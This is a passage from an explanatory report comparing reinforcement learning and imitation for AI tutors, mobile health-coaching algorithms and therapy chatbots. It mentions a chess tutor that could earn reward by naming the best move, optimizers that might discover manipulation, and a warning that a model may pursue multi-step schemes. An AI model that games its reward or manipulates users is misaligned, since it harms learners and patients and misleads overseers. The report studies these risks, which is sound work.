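Reinforcement learning changes a habit only if the habit scores differently from the alternatives. The training compares 16 dialogues about the same problem. If they all score 0.24, whether the tutor tells the student the answer or guides them to it, the training doesn't discourage telling. Telling was the tutor's default because it had earlier been trained as a question-answering assistant. With the checks, a dialogue with telling scores −0.2, which is 0.44 less than one with guiding. The tutor's instructions also prohibited stating the answer first, but evidently that wasn't enough.

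A real student would probably have learned less from copying, as the students in Turkey did. If so, the gain failed to distinguish teaching from giving answers partly because the simulated student learns too easily from copied work. The checks make up for this by adding what researchers know about human learners. EDUARDO therefore trains on both outcomes and an expert rule about how to teach.

The comparison used one training run per version and only the smallest tutor, so it can't establish that every part is necessary. Even with the checks, the largest EDUARDO tutor gave away the solution in 9 percent of dialogues after training, the same as before. The measured rate also depends on who is judging. Macina and colleagues found that a TutorRL tutor gave away the solution in 83 percent of dialogues, far above the rates the TutorRL paper reports for tutors trained with a penalty. One likely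 reason is that EDUARDO's rule also counts naming the method too early as giving away the solution.

### Moves that pay off within one problem

The reward doesn't specify which teaching moves to use, so the moves the tutor learned show what the training favored. Macina and colleagues classified the largest tutor's moves in 100 situations from real lessons, with a simulated student that wasn't used in training.

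| Move | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Guiding questions | 23.2% | 41.4% |
| Asking the student to justify a step | 9.0% | 21.8% |
| Explaining | 18.5% | 3.9% |
| Supplying answers | 15.5% | 2.2% |
| Affirming the student | 1.7% | 2.0% |

The checks account for the drop in explaining and supplying answers, but not for the rise in requests for justification, since the tutor could have passed the checks with hints or analogies. When a tutor asks why a step works, the student writes the reasoning in its own turn, where it remains visible during the test. Many good teachers also ask for justification, and the reward didn't have to specify it.

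The tutor's requests for independent work fell to zero. A teacher usually withdraws help over many problems, until the student can manage alone. An EDUARDO dialogue covers one problem and ends with a test, so withdrawing help uses up a turn, and its benefit comes after the test, too late to affect training.

Suppose letting the student struggle alone lowers the gain on the current problem's test from 0.30 to 0.20, but raises the gain on each of the next five problems by 0.05. Stepping back then loses the tutor 0.10 if only the current problem counts, but gains it 0.15 overall if all six count. EDUARDO's horizon is much longer than a single reply, since every turn in a dialogue of up to 22 turns gets credit for the test at the end. The tutor learned to ask for justification with this horizon, but it was too short for the tutor to learn to withdraw help.

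Putting several problems into one dialogue might not be enough to fix this. The simulated student is a fixed model whose only memory is the conversation. It doesn't become more confident by succeeding alone or lazier by getting too much help. Training could reward a tutor for withdrawing help only if doing so benefited the simulated student roughly as it would a person.

### An algorithm that chooses the exercises

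Macina and colleagues evaluated EDUARDO with simulated students and recorded lessons. *Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (Chung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of a different kind of system with real students, in a five-month Python course at ten high schools in Taipei. All the students had the same lectures and the same chatbot, which had instructions to withhold answers. For half of the students, chosen at random, an algorithm picked the difficulty of each practice problem. The others worked through a fixed sequence from easy to hard.

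The researchers analyzed 770 of the 1,047 students who took part, leaving out groups such as dropouts and students suspected of cheating. On a final written exam without any devices, students with the algorithm scored 0.15 standard deviations higher than those without it. On a bell curve, that would move an average student to about the 56th percentile. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95 percent confidence interval from about 0.02 to 0.28. Beginners gained 0.215 standard deviations, while students with some experience of Python gained almost nothing.

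The algorithm estimates how many serious attempts a student would need to solve a standard problem. A language model counts the attempts, ignoring resubmissions that only change the spacing or fix a typo. The algorithm also estimates how fast the student is learning, assuming that harder problems teach more. Before each problem, it simulates the next ten problems 50 times for each of four difficulty levels. It assigns the level with the best average result, then updates its estimates based on how the student does.

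The simulated futures earn points for matching a pace that experts set in advance. The right difficulty earns 1 point, and each level above or below it costs 0.25. Take a fairly slow learner who needs five attempts at first and would eventually need only one. The right level is easy until the expected number of attempts falls to 3.4, medium until 2.6, hard until 1.8, and very hard from then on. In the algorithm's model, one such student's expected attempts fall to 4.1, 3.5 and 2.9 over three easy problems, then to 2.3 after a medium one and 1.7 after a hard one. (In the real course, everyone also had to solve at least two medium, two hard and two very hard problems in each module.)

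The algorithm's reward, in both training and planning, was based on an expert's idea of good pacing. The exam only showed afterwards that this idea had worked. The Taipei result is therefore better evidence for using expert forecasts than for training on learning gains. The algorithm also had no chance to learn tricks for raising exam scores, because it was never rewarded for them.

Planning ten problems ahead may have mattered less than it sounds. If the algorithm knew a student's level exactly, it could earn the full point every time by choosing the matching difficulty, so planning helps only because the estimates are uncertain. In principle, planning could lead the algorithm to favor problems that are slightly too hard, since in the model these move a student sooner toward the top level, where "very hard" is always the right choice. This would be a mild version of how the news recommender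 makes its users easier to predict. Students with the algorithm did get harder problems on average, but they may have been ready for them.

Both groups completed about the same number of problems, but students with the algorithm spent more time on the platform and made more attempts, even though the algorithm was not rewarded for keeping them there. A statistical analysis suggests that this accounts for nearly all of the gain. Chung and colleagues caution that they didn't assign the extra time at random, so something else could explain both the time and the scores. If the analysis is right, time on the platform went with learning, unlike the time companion apps gain by making people feel guilty about leaving.

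### Limiting what the system can do

The Taipei algorithm can only choose one of four difficulty levels, so it can't flatter a student, invent a fact or ask for a good rating. Teaching assistants had checked all 400 problems, 40 in each of ten modules, before the course began. They couldn't have checked everything a chatbot might write.

Restricting the algorithm to approved exercises is a different safeguard from shortening its horizon. It can plan ahead because any plan it finds is made of those exercises. Rewarding later outcomes might therefore be safer here than with a chatbot that writes freely.

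The developer's choice of outcome would still matter. If the reward were student satisfaction, the algorithm could assign easy problems all term, leaving students pleased with how well they were doing. If the reward were the average exam score of the students who stayed, it could assign very hard problems that drove weak students away. The rule requiring a minimum number of harder problems would prevent only the easy assignments.

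Limiting an AI to a small set of actions also doesn't protect people if the items themselves are harmful. A video recommender only chooses from a list, but it can lead Bob to conspiracy theories if the list contains them. Some sequences of harmless items can also have effects that no single item has. With four levels and 15 problems, each module has about a billion possible sequences. That is too many to check, so the developer can check each problem but has to limit the sequences with general rules.

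The Taipei chatbot wrote its own replies, but the algorithm's reward didn't train it. In *Learning to Prompt* (Chang, Hogan and colleagues, 2026), training affects the conversation more directly. The system picks one of 20 sets of tutoring instructions, all checked by education experts, and gives it to a language model that tutors the student. One set, for example, tells the tutor to have the student explain the topic. Training can change how often the system uses each set, but not the wording of replies. This limits what the system can learn, though the chatbot may still say things the experts didn't foresee.

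The researchers trained the system with simulated students, using a score based on 14 features of a good tutoring conversation, and then continued with real ones. In simulation, it scored 0.694, compared with 0.647 for the instructions already in use on a Dutch tutoring platform. That advantage disappeared in a trial with 359 high-school students, where the new system scored 0.565 and the existing instructions scored 0.569. Students who used the new system were also no more likely to go on to practice exercises, except when it varied its choices at random, and that difference wasn't statistically significant. The live version had much less training in simulation than the version in the benchmark, which may explain part of the gap. The simulated students also may not have behaved enough like real ones.

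### Do simulated students learn like real ones?

A simulated student may make different mistakes from a real student, or it may respond differently to help. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) measure these two errors separately in *StudentSim*. They built 60 simulators: 30 of chess players, 15 of people learning English and 15 of maths students. Each is a small model trained first on the records of many students and then on those of one person.

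Fidelity measures how closely the simulator's answers match the real student's. In chess, for instance, it is how often the simulator picks the move the player made. Responsiveness measures how often the simulator corrects a mistake after reading a tutor's guidance. GPT-5.4 serves as a comparison because developers often ask a general-purpose model to play the student.

| Subject | Fidelity, StudentSim | Fidelity, GPT-5.4 | Responsiveness, StudentSim | Responsiveness, GPT-5.4 |
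|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 0.52 | 0.23 | 0.91 | 0.72 |
| English writing | 0.56 | 0.51 | 0.64 | 0.60 |
| Maths | 0.64 | 0.61 | 0.92 | 0.71 |

The fidelity scores suggest that records of real mistakes help, most clearly in chess. But on four-option questions, even the best maths simulators picked a different answer from the real student about a third of the time.

The responsiveness scores are harder to interpret because they measure whether the simulator reaches the correct answer after guidance, not whether the real student would have. If a real student corrects half of their mistakes after a hint, an accurate simulator would also correct half and score 0.5, while one that always understood the hint would score 1. For chess and maths, a language model wrote the guidance afterwards, so there is no record of real students responding to it. Yang and colleagues chose this measure because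 a simulator that ignores guidance can't train a tutor. A simulator that understands every explanation can't teach a tutor to notice confusion either. Simulated therapy clients have a similar flaw when they give in after a few turns.

EDUARDO instead uses an ordinary language model as the student, without giving it a persona. The model really can't solve the problem, so the tutor has to find out what is wrong. The model's mistakes may still differ from those of a fourteen-year-old, and a tutor trained with a single model could learn to correct weaknesses particular to that model.

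Yang and colleagues also used a simulated student to train a chess tutor. The tutor comments on a bad move, the student chooses again, and a chess engine scores the improvement. Chess players then compared the trained tutor with two others.

| Tutor | Comments without a misleading error | Guidance (1 to 5) | Personalization (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 75.7% | 2.99 | 2.80 |
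| Trained with GPT-5.4 as the student | 71.6% | 3.08 | 2.42 |
| Trained with StudentSim | 90.5% | 3.31 | 3.93 |

The simulator may not explain all of the third tutor's improvement. The tutor's reward had two extra parts, one for following the intended teaching style and one that penalized false descriptions of the board, and these could explain much of the improvement in personalization and accuracy. The student also chose a move again in the same position with the tutor's comment visible, so the tutor could earn the reward by naming the best move, as in TutorRL. The players rated the comments, but nobody tested whether reading them made people better at chess.

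Simulating a whole course would be harder than simulating one answer. Radmehr, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *To Align Long, Plan Short*, simulated students in a physics game and a virtual pharmacy, where a session can include more than a hundred actions. When a model chose one action at a time, it tended to stop acting like the kind of student it was simulating. It was more consistent when it planned a stretch of behavior first. But when the researchers had only three real examples of each kind of student, the simulations covered less of the range of real behavior. Students who behave unusually are often the ones who most need help, so a tutor trained on such simulations might do worst with them.

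### What the tests don't measure

EDUARDO tests the student right after the lesson, so it doesn't measure retention. The five-minute test in Roediger and Karpicke's experiment was unaided, but a tutor trained on it would still have learned to recommend rereading, which was the worse method a week later. The Taipei exam came at the end of a five-month course, so it required some memory of earlier modules, but the trial didn't test students again later.

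A delayed test would detect this, but the horizon would be longer and the reward slower and noisier. With a simulated student, it would also require a realistic model of forgetting. Yang and colleagues leave that to future work.

Far transfer means applying what one has learned to a situation that looks quite different. EDUARDO's test problems keep the original problem's structure and change only the numbers or the story. A student who can find r² − 5r + 10 may not think of the same trick in a physics problem, where nothing suggests it. Training on close variants doesn't reward a tutor for teaching students to recognize when a method applies.

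A simulated student doesn't get bored or skip the next lesson, so its motivation matters little. Macina and colleagues point out that their reward gives the tutor no incentive to encourage students, and affirmations stayed at about 2 percent of its moves. A tutor that answers every step with another question might drive some real teenagers away before they learn anything. In Taipei, similar shares of both groups dropped out, so the algorithm doesn't seem to have driven students away. The extra time students spent could reflect motivation or just harder problems.

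An unaided test reveals one kind of dependence, because a student who can't work without the tutor will fail it. But it can miss a loss of willingness to try, which Liu and colleagues found signs of. In Taipei, both groups had the chatbot throughout the course, so comparing them can't show whether it made students reliant on it. EDUARDO's simulated student makes all 16 attempts at every test, so a tutor that taught people to give up sooner would lose no reward.

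## How do health-coaching algorithms handle delayed effects?

A tutor that steps back gives up a little now for a later benefit. A walking app's reminder can do the opposite, getting someone moving today but making them more likely to ignore the next ten. In mobile health coaching, an algorithm decides several times a day whether to send such a prompt, based on things like the time and the user's location and recent activity. Trackers record what the user does next, so researchers can measure the effects of individual prompts.

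### Randomizing every decision

HeartSteps is an app that suggests short bouts of activity suited to the user's situation. *Efficacy of Contextually Tailored Suggestions for Physical Activity* (2019) reports its first trial, which followed 44 adults for six weeks. Five times a day, the app randomly either sent a suggestion or did not. This design, called a micro-randomized trial, randomized each person about 200 times, rather than once as in an ordinary trial.

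The researchers estimated the immediate effect by comparing step counts in the half hour after each decision. A walking suggestion added 59 steps on average, or 24 percent. At the start of the study it added 271 steps, or 107 percent, but the effect shrank over the following weeks. Suggestions to break up long periods of sitting had no detectable effect.

The same randomization helps researchers study delayed effects. The number of suggestions someone received over the past few days depends partly on chance, so researchers can compare how people respond to the next one after receiving many or few. Liao, Greenewald and colleagues (2019) report in *Personalized HeartSteps* that after more suggestions, people seemed to respond less to the next one and to walk less later on. The decline over the whole six weeks is harder to explain, because the app may have lost its novelty, which could happen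 even if it sent few suggestions.

The trial needed only 44 people because each person provided many comparisons and the outcome came within half an hour. A study of how one chatbot reply affects later well-being would need far more people.

### Bandits and full reinforcement learning

Most health-coaching apps use a contextual bandit, an algorithm that learns which action brings the largest immediate reward in each context. Full reinforcement learning also counts later rewards, so it has to estimate how each action changes the person's later state.

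A plain bandit algorithm would send too many walking suggestions, since the benefit is immediate and the annoyance comes later. Full reinforcement learning could in principle learn to send fewer, but it would have only a few hundred observations per person, and these are noisy, partly because a wrist tracker can mistake hand movements for steps. Gazi, Guo and colleagues (2026) explain in *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* that estimates of long-term effects would have varied too much to be useful.

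HeartSteps and Oralytics, an app that encourages toothbrushing, both keep the bandit and add one quantity to it. Under full reinforcement learning, sending a prompt is the best choice when

immediate gain > η

Here η (eta) is the delayed cost, or how much more future reward is expected if the app sends nothing now. A plain bandit sets η to 0. HeartSteps estimates it from data, while Oralytics uses a formula its designers wrote.

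### HeartSteps: an estimated cost

The second version of HeartSteps, which Liao and colleagues designed, uses the logarithm of the number of steps in the next 30 minutes as its immediate reward. It also keeps a running total of recent suggestions, called the dosage. At each decision, the new dosage is

0.95 × old dosage + 1, if the app has sent any suggestion since the last decision

0.95 × old dosage, if not

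A suggestion counts half as much toward the dosage after about 14 decisions, or just under three days. If the app sent a suggestion at every decision, the dosage would climb toward 20.

Every night, the algorithm recalculates the delayed cost with a simplified model of the user, in which suggestions affect the future only through the dosage:

η = γ × (future reward after staying silent − future reward after sending)

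When Liao and colleagues tried several discount factors on data from the first trial, γ = 0.9 worked best. This corresponds to a horizon of roughly ten decisions, or two days.

Suppose Elena has just finished lunch. The algorithm estimates that a suggestion would raise her immediate reward by 0.20 (standard deviation 0.10), or about 22 percent more steps. The table uses invented numbers to show the decision at two dosages with the same immediate gain.

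| | Dosage of 3 | Dosage of 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Future reward after staying silent | 50.0 | 48.0 |
| Future reward after sending | 49.9 | 47.7 |
| Delayed cost η | 0.09 | 0.27 |
| Probability that the gain exceeds the cost | 86% | 24% |
| Probability of sending | 80% | 24% |

The algorithm sets the probability of sending the suggestion equal to the probability that the gain exceeds the loss, but keeps it between 10 and 80 percent so that it continues to experiment. A plain bandit with the same limits would send it with 80 percent probability at both dosages.

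In simulations based on 37 people from the first trial, this algorithm earned more total reward than a plain bandit for 29 of them. The two algorithms also differed in how they modeled the reward, so accounting for delayed effects may not explain the whole improvement.

A pilot with eight real users showed that the algorithm's penalty for delayed effects could react too slowly. One user's response to suggestions began to fade around July 10, but the algorithm didn't start to cut back until about July 16. For another user, the suggestions seemed to have no effect, yet the algorithm kept sending them with a probability of 20 to 40 percent. Liao and colleagues said they were revising the algorithm in response.

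Ghosh, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Did we personalize?*, later checked whether the algorithm had learned anything about individuals or only seemed to. They analyzed the 63 of 91 users with enough data. For 17 of them, the algorithm had consistently favored sending suggestions. They then reran the algorithm in 500 simulated trials in which suggestions had no benefit, and none produced as many such users. The algorithm therefore probably learned that some people benefit. But all 91 users had the same algorithm, so the study can't show whether they walked more than they would have with random suggestions, or whether accounting for the delayed negative effects of suggestions helped.

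### Oralytics: a designed cost

Oralytics is for people at risk of dental disease. Twice a day, an hour before the user's usual brushing time, it decides whether to send a prompt, and an electric toothbrush records what happens. Trella, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Reward Design For An Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm Supporting Oral Self-Care*, define the reward as

R = Q − C

Q is the brushing time in seconds, minus any time spent pressing too hard, up to a maximum of 180. C is the designed cost. It is 0 if the app stays silent. If the app sends a prompt, C is the sum of two penalties:

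- 100 if the user has been brushing well (more than 111 seconds on average) and has received prompts at more than about half of recent decisions
- 100 if the user has received prompts at more than about 80 percent of recent decisions, however well they brush

"Recent" means the past week, with the latest days counting most. The researchers chose these values before the trial and planned to revisit them.

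Suppose a user has averaged 118 seconds of good brushing and received prompts at 60 percent of recent decisions. The algorithm expects 115 seconds without a prompt and 125 with one, so a plain bandit would send the prompt. The designed penalty subtracts 100 from the value of sending, which leaves 25, compared with 115 for not sending, so the algorithm sends nothing. If the user had averaged only 70 seconds, there would be no penalty, and a prompt that added ten seconds would be worth sending.

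The 100-second penalty is longer than people in the earlier data brushed on average, which was only about 80 seconds, so hardly any prompt could add enough brushing time to make up for it. In practice, the penalty is close to a ban on prompting people too often.

The designers had no data on how quickly people tire of prompts, because nobody in their earlier studies had received any, so they simulated users who respond less after too many prompts. The algorithm with no penalty did worst in every simulated setting. However, the simulated users tired of prompts under exactly the conditions that triggered the penalty. The test therefore shows that the penalty helps if people react as the designers expected, but it provides no evidence that people react that way.

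The formula also leaves out delayed benefits. C can never be negative, so a prompt that helped someone form a lasting habit would earn no extra credit when the app sent it.

*A Deployed Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm In An Oral Health Clinical Trial* (Trella, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes the first trial, which enrolled 79 patients from dental clinics in Los Angeles for 70 days each and produced usable data from 72. The algorithm learned to favor an evening prompt for people who had been brushing badly, had received few prompts and hadn't opened the app the day before. It learned not to favor a morning prompt for people who were already brushing well, had received more prompts and had opened the app. A check similar to the one for HeartSteps suggested that both patterns were real, but that a third could easily have arisen by chance. Because the reward included the designed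 penalty, the algorithm may have avoided some prompts because of that penalty and not because they failed to improve brushing. The paper doesn't report whether the prompts improved brushing overall.

The trial data also revealed a problem that the formula didn't cover. Participants gave their usual brushing times before the trial, and the app used these times throughout. *Learning When to Intervene on Habitual Behaviors* (2026) points out that people's actual brushing times can drift from the ones they reported. Prompts can then stop working because they come at the wrong time, even if the user isn't tired of them.

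A larger trial is now comparing the coaching with standard feedback over 19 weeks, according to the clinical trial listing site Veeva. Tundra Space's *Personalized Digital Behavior Change Interventions to Optimize Oral Hygiene Behaviors* gives a target of 230 participants and a completion date of September 2027.

### Longer trials and larger ones

The HeartSteps researchers have also run a year-long micro-randomized trial, described in *Advancing Behavioral Intervention and Theory Development for Mobile Health*. A year is long enough to observe fatigue that a six-week study would miss, but people who tire of an app may stop providing data. *A dynamic Bayesian network approach to modeling engagement and walking behavior* analyzed ten participants from this trial, selected partly because they had relatively little missing data, so the sample probably leaves out the people who lost interest.

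A newer version of HeartSteps is for heart patients. According to TrialX, another site that lists trials, a three-month pilot with 60 patients will test suggestions meant to get them to exercise more and to associate activity with positive feelings. Step counts in the half hour after a suggestion would capture little of the change in feelings, and Gazi and colleagues report that the latest versions use a different reward.

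The largest recent trial used a contextual bandit without a term for delayed negative effects. Lee, Hegde and colleagues (2026), in *A Personalized Exercise Assistant Using Reinforcement Learning*, enrolled 13,463 Fitbit users for two months and analyzed data from 7,711 of them. One group received no study messages. The other three received one message a day, with its content and time chosen at random, by fixed rules based on a survey, or by the bandit. The bandit's reward was the change from the user's usual step count over the next 24 hours.

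| Bandit group compared with | Extra daily steps, month 1 | Extra daily steps, month 2 |
|---|---|---|
| No messages | 296 | 210 |
| Random messages | 218 | 147 (not significant) |
| Fixed rules | 238 | 135 (not significant) |

Users may have grown tired of the messages by the second month, but the estimates are too imprecise to show that the bandit's advantage really shrank. The bandit had to send a message every day, so it couldn't respond to fatigue by skipping days. The analysis excluded people who rarely wore their trackers, and the messages may have annoyed some of them.

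The group without messages took 390 more steps a day in the first month than before the study. The HeartSteps pilot had no group without messages. Its users averaged 125 more steps in the half hour after each decision than in the week before suggestions began, but some of them might have walked more without the suggestions.

### From prompts to conversations

Language-model coaches can discuss a user's goals and obstacles instead of sending a prewritten prompt. Few studies have measured whether this changes what people do. The review *Large language models for promoting physical activity*, published in July 2026, found 13 studies, of which only three collected objective data on activity and only two followed people over time.

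*Bloom* (2025) reports a four-week experiment with 54 people. One group used an app with a language-model coach that drew on motivational interviewing, and the other used the same app without the language-model features. Activity rose in both groups, with no significant difference between them. People with the coach reported enjoying activity more and believing more strongly in its benefits, so a developer who measured only attitudes would have judged the coach more favorably. These attitudes might lead to more activity later, but four weeks is too short to tell, and a study this small could miss a moderate difference in activity. *MoveMentor* (Vandelanotte, Trost and colleagues, 2025) describes a planned trial of an activity assistant that combines a language model with reinforcement learning, but only the protocol has been published.

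The experiment with *Bloom* tested the coach as a whole, so it can't show whether particular replies had delayed harms. A developer could study this by borrowing the HeartSteps method. For example, when a user keeps asking whether someone's ambiguous messages are a sign of romantic interest, the chatbot could choose at random between reassuring the user and asking what they have noticed, as long as either reply would be reasonable. The developer could then measure how soon the user returns with the same worry, and whether this depends on how much reassurance they have had lately. If repeated reassurance made things worse, the developer could subtract a penalty that grows with the recent dosage of reassurance.

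Unlike a rating, the dosage measures what the chatbot did, so the chatbot couldn't reduce the penalty by persuading the user that all was well. But reassurance is harder to count than prompts, because a person or a model would have to identify it. The outcome also takes longer to appear than a step count and is harder to interpret. A user who stops mentioning a worry may have got over it or may have given up on the chatbot.

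The developer would also have to know which effects to look for. HeartSteps can only send an approved suggestion or send nothing, so its designers could concentrate on fatigue. A chatbot that writes freely might make users less willing to ask their friends for advice, or less confident in their own judgment. Each effect would need its own measure and estimated penalty, and a penalty for too much reassurance would do nothing to prevent either one.

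## Is imitating experts safer than optimizing outcomes?

A developer can penalize repeated reassurance only after realizing that it might do harm. In imitation learning, the developer collects examples of experts at work and trains a model to reproduce what they did, without scoring the results. This doesn't require listing the possible harms in advance.

### Copying a plan without a reward for it

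Suppose a therapist is treating the man who fears elevators. In the first session, she asks what he expects to happen if he gets into one. In the second, they rank the situations he avoids, from easiest to hardest. In the third, she suggests riding up one floor together. The first two sessions prepare him for the third, and he may not notice any benefit for weeks.

To imitate her, a developer shows a model the conversation up to a certain point and trains it to predict her next reply. Training increases this quantity, added up over all her replies:

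log P(her actual reply | the conversation so far)

P is the probability that the model assigns to the words she used. After two sessions like these, therapists tend to suggest a first ride, so the model learns to suggest one too. The model reads the man's reactions as part of the conversation, but they don't count toward the score. Her suggestion in the third session would get the same score whether he later recovered, dropped out or came to depend on her. The model can therefore carry out a plan that takes weeks without having been rewarded for later results.

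Reinforcement learning searches for replies that score well, so it can discover kinds of manipulation that nobody demonstrated. Imitation doesn't involve this search, so a perfect copy of a group of therapists would manipulate clients about as often as those therapists do, and in the same ways.

This is reassuring only if the therapists are good. A model trained on transcripts of a con artist who slowly gains people's trust would learn to deceive people the same way. Farquhar and colleagues similarly warn that a model with an instilled "character" may pursue multi-step schemes that its reinforcement learning never encouraged. The quality of demonstrations also varies a lot. *Safety Mechanisms and Risk Mitigation in Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots* (Olisaeloka, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 21 studies of such chatbots and found that 12 had fine-tuned a model, which means training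 an existing model further on selected data. One team used 80 annotated counseling cases, while another combined public conversations with synthetic ones.

The model also has to stay in situations like those in the transcripts. If it departs from expert practice in 2 percent of its replies, about 64 percent of 50-reply conversations will contain at least one departure. The therapist never made that mistake, so the transcripts may not show how to recover from it, and one error can lead to others.

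Finally, the developer mustn't select for influence later on, for example by releasing whichever version keeps clients longest or by training only on the therapists whose clients rated them highest.

### What transcripts leave out

Therabot, a therapy chatbot from Dartmouth College, failed twice when it was trained by imitation. The psychologist Nicholas Jacobson, who began developing it with the psychiatrist Michael Heinz in 2019, described both attempts in *Can a Chatbot Treat Depression?* (2025), an episode of the podcast *What's Your Problem?* The team first trained a model on hundreds of thousands of conversations from online peer-support forums. When a user said they felt depressed and asked what to do, the model replied that it could hardly get out of bed and wanted its life to be over.

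The team then switched to thousands of videos used to train psychotherapists. The new model answered the same question with "mm-hmm," and within about five turns it often traced the person's problems to their parents. Clinicians found about one in ten of its replies acceptable. Jacobson points out that "mm-hmm" can be a good response when the client can see the therapist nodding, but it doesn't work in a chat window.

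A transcript can also omit the reason for a reply. Suppose half of the clients who say "I'm fine" are close to tears, and the therapist gently presses only those. The words are the same in both cases, so a model trained on the text learns to press half the time but can't tell which clients to press, and it makes the wrong choice with about half of them. Dominic Candido, a psychologist who isn't involved with Therabot, makes a similar objection in Valley News (2026). He teaches trainees to work out who a patient is before choosing a technique, partly from behavior and emotional reactions that a text chatbot can't observe.

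### Copying average tutors

Even a model with all the relevant information would copy ordinary practice, including its faults. Macina and colleagues, who trained the EDUARDO tutors on simulated learning gains, report that the human tutors in one benchmark spent about 29 percent of their moves telling students answers or solving problems with them. Some of this was probably justified, because a beginner who is stuck may need an explanation. But a model that imitated these tutors faithfully would make such moves just as often, whether or not they helped.

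Macina and colleagues say that general-purpose models score poorly on teaching because their mix of moves resembles that of these tutors. This is weaker evidence against imitation than it sounds, because nobody had trained the models to copy these tutors and the two mixes still differed considerably. With ordinary instructions, the models scored only 0.31 to 0.48 out of 1 for how rigorously they pushed students to reason, but the largest EDUARDO tutor scored only 0.44. When the instructions described what the benchmark rewards, Claude Opus 4.8 rose from 0.48 to 0.92 and EDUARDO to 0.67. A written description of good teaching may therefore improve a tutor without any demonstrations, although these instructions also described how the benchmark would grade the models.

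Imitation is also a poor way to discover better methods. A model that perfectly copied teachers should at best tie with them on average. In 500 situations from recorded maths lessons, an automatic scorer rated EDUARDO's reply higher than the human teacher's 89 percent of the time. The model EDUARDO started from already beat the teacher 82 percent of the time, so the extra training accounts for only a small part of the lead. The scorer judged single replies, and no students were taught with them.

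Training on teachers' dialogues can also weaken other skills. Macina and colleagues cite earlier studies in which such fine-tuning taught models to behave like tutors but made them worse at solving maths problems. Perhaps this is because good tutors rarely write out whole solutions, so the dialogues give a model little practice at solving problems. The loss matters because a tutor that can't solve a problem may not notice where a student went wrong. EDUARDO's largest tutor kept its problem-solving accuracy through reinforcement learning.

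### Writing the demonstrations from scratch

For its third attempt, Jacobson's team wrote its own conversations. Team members went chapter by chapter through treatment manuals tested in randomized trials. For each technique that suited a chat, they invented a client with a problem and a personality, then wrote both sides of the dialogue, giving the therapist the replies they wanted from the chatbot. Another member reviewed each dialogue. About 100 people have spent more than 100,000 hours on the project.

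The team was now satisfied with about 90 percent of the model's replies. It spent the next two years trying to provoke harmful ones, for example by asking for weight-loss advice, which is dangerous for someone with an eating disorder. Whenever the model failed, the team added more training data.

This method avoids copying whatever therapists happen to do, but it relies on the writers' predictions of what will help. The manuals provide some support for those predictions, although trials test a whole treatment rather than each sentence.

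In *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment*, Heinz, Mackin, Trudeau and colleagues (2025) tested Therabot on 210 adults with depression, generalized anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder. Half got Therabot and half went on a waiting list. For four weeks the app prompted users every day to talk to it, and for another four they could keep using it without prompts. Symptoms fell significantly more in the Therabot group at both four and eight weeks.

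Dartmouth's *Nicholas Jacobson Recognized for Foundational Therabot Trial* (2026) reports average reductions of 51 percent in depressive symptoms, 31 percent in anxiety and 19 percent in eating-disorder concerns. These figures are changes from Therabot users' own starting scores, so they include improvement that would have happened anyway. In the depression group, scores fell by 7.9 points over eight weeks for people using Therabot and by 4.2 points for those on the waiting list.

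People on a waiting list get no attention and have little reason to expect to improve, so the trial can't show how much of the benefit came from the expert dialogues. Heinz and colleagues call for a comparison with another active treatment. The follow-up also ended while users still had the chatbot, so the trial didn't test how they would cope without it.

Clinicians supervised the chatbot throughout. During the first half of the trial, Jacobson read nearly every message, usually within an hour. Staff stepped in 15 times over safety concerns, such as suicidal thoughts, and 13 times to correct Therabot. Some users described symptoms of a sexually transmitted disease, and Therabot suggested treatments instead of sending them to a doctor. Jacobson thought the advice was fairly reasonable, but the team hadn't anticipated the situation. The trial also excluded people with severe depression, mania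 or psychosis. Olisaeloka and colleagues doubt that anyone could review every message in a widely used service.

Therabot's training didn't reward it for making people attached to it. According to Valley News, the team has never trained it on participants' conversations, so users' gratitude couldn't have shaped its replies. Users nevertheless reported a working alliance similar to that in ordinary outpatient therapy, and Heinz says some seemed disappointed when the trial ended. Some used Therabot in the middle of the night when they couldn't sleep. Candido doesn't make himself available for questions at all hours because he thinks constant availability can create dependency. A model can learn from dialogues what a therapist says in a session, but it can't learn from them that the client then has to manage alone until the next one.

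As of August 2026, Therabot was available only in research studies. Jacobson and Heinz have founded a company to release it more widely.

### Later trials of therapy chatbots

A small trial suggests why a comparison with an active treatment matters. *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot* (Kuta, Novak and colleagues, 2026) randomly assigned 147 adults to a structured therapy chatbot, ordinary ChatGPT or no intervention for three weeks. The therapy chatbot's instructions and design followed a form of brief counseling. Compared with no intervention, it reduced scores on the main depression questionnaire by 0.47 standard deviations, and ChatGPT reduced them by 0.44. The two chatbots didn't differ significantly on any measure, but the trial was too small to rule out a useful difference. The participants also weren't in psychiatric treatment, so the result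 may not apply to patients like those in the Therabot trial.

A much larger trial, *Efficacy of a Conversational AI Agent for Psychiatric Symptoms* (Shoshani, Gurfinkel and colleagues, 2026), assigned 995 distressed university students in Israel to an AI platform, face-to-face group therapy or a waiting list for 12 weeks. On a 21-point anxiety scale, the AI group improved by 2.17 points more than the therapy group and 2.15 points more than the waiting list. On this measure, group therapy therefore did no better than the waiting list, which made it easy to beat. The trial tested the whole platform, so it can't show whether training an AI to imitate experts works better than training it in other ways.

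*The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots for anxiety and depression* (2026) combined eight studies with 1,161 participants and found that the chatbots had almost no effect on anxiety. But across ten studies, they reduced depression by 0.40 standard deviations.

### Imitating only the better replies

A developer who wants a model to do better than the average expert can start with imitation and then optimize a little. In quantilization, a method proposed by the AI safety researcher Jessica Taylor, the developer ranks the experts' actions by a score and has the model imitate only the top fraction, q. This is ordinary imitation when q = 1, and as q gets closer to 0, the model's behavior approaches the highest-scoring action any expert took.

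Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, explains that the model can't choose any action more than 1/q times as often as the experts did. It will therefore never do something the experts never did, however well that would score. The method relies on the experts' behavior to show what the score leaves out. *When to use quantilization* argues that experts may forget to penalize a certain failure but probably won't commit it often themselves.

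Suppose a developer has many expert replies to a lonely client, along with the client's rating of each. The developer can't see how much each reply really helps. In this invented example, ratings and benefits use the same scale:

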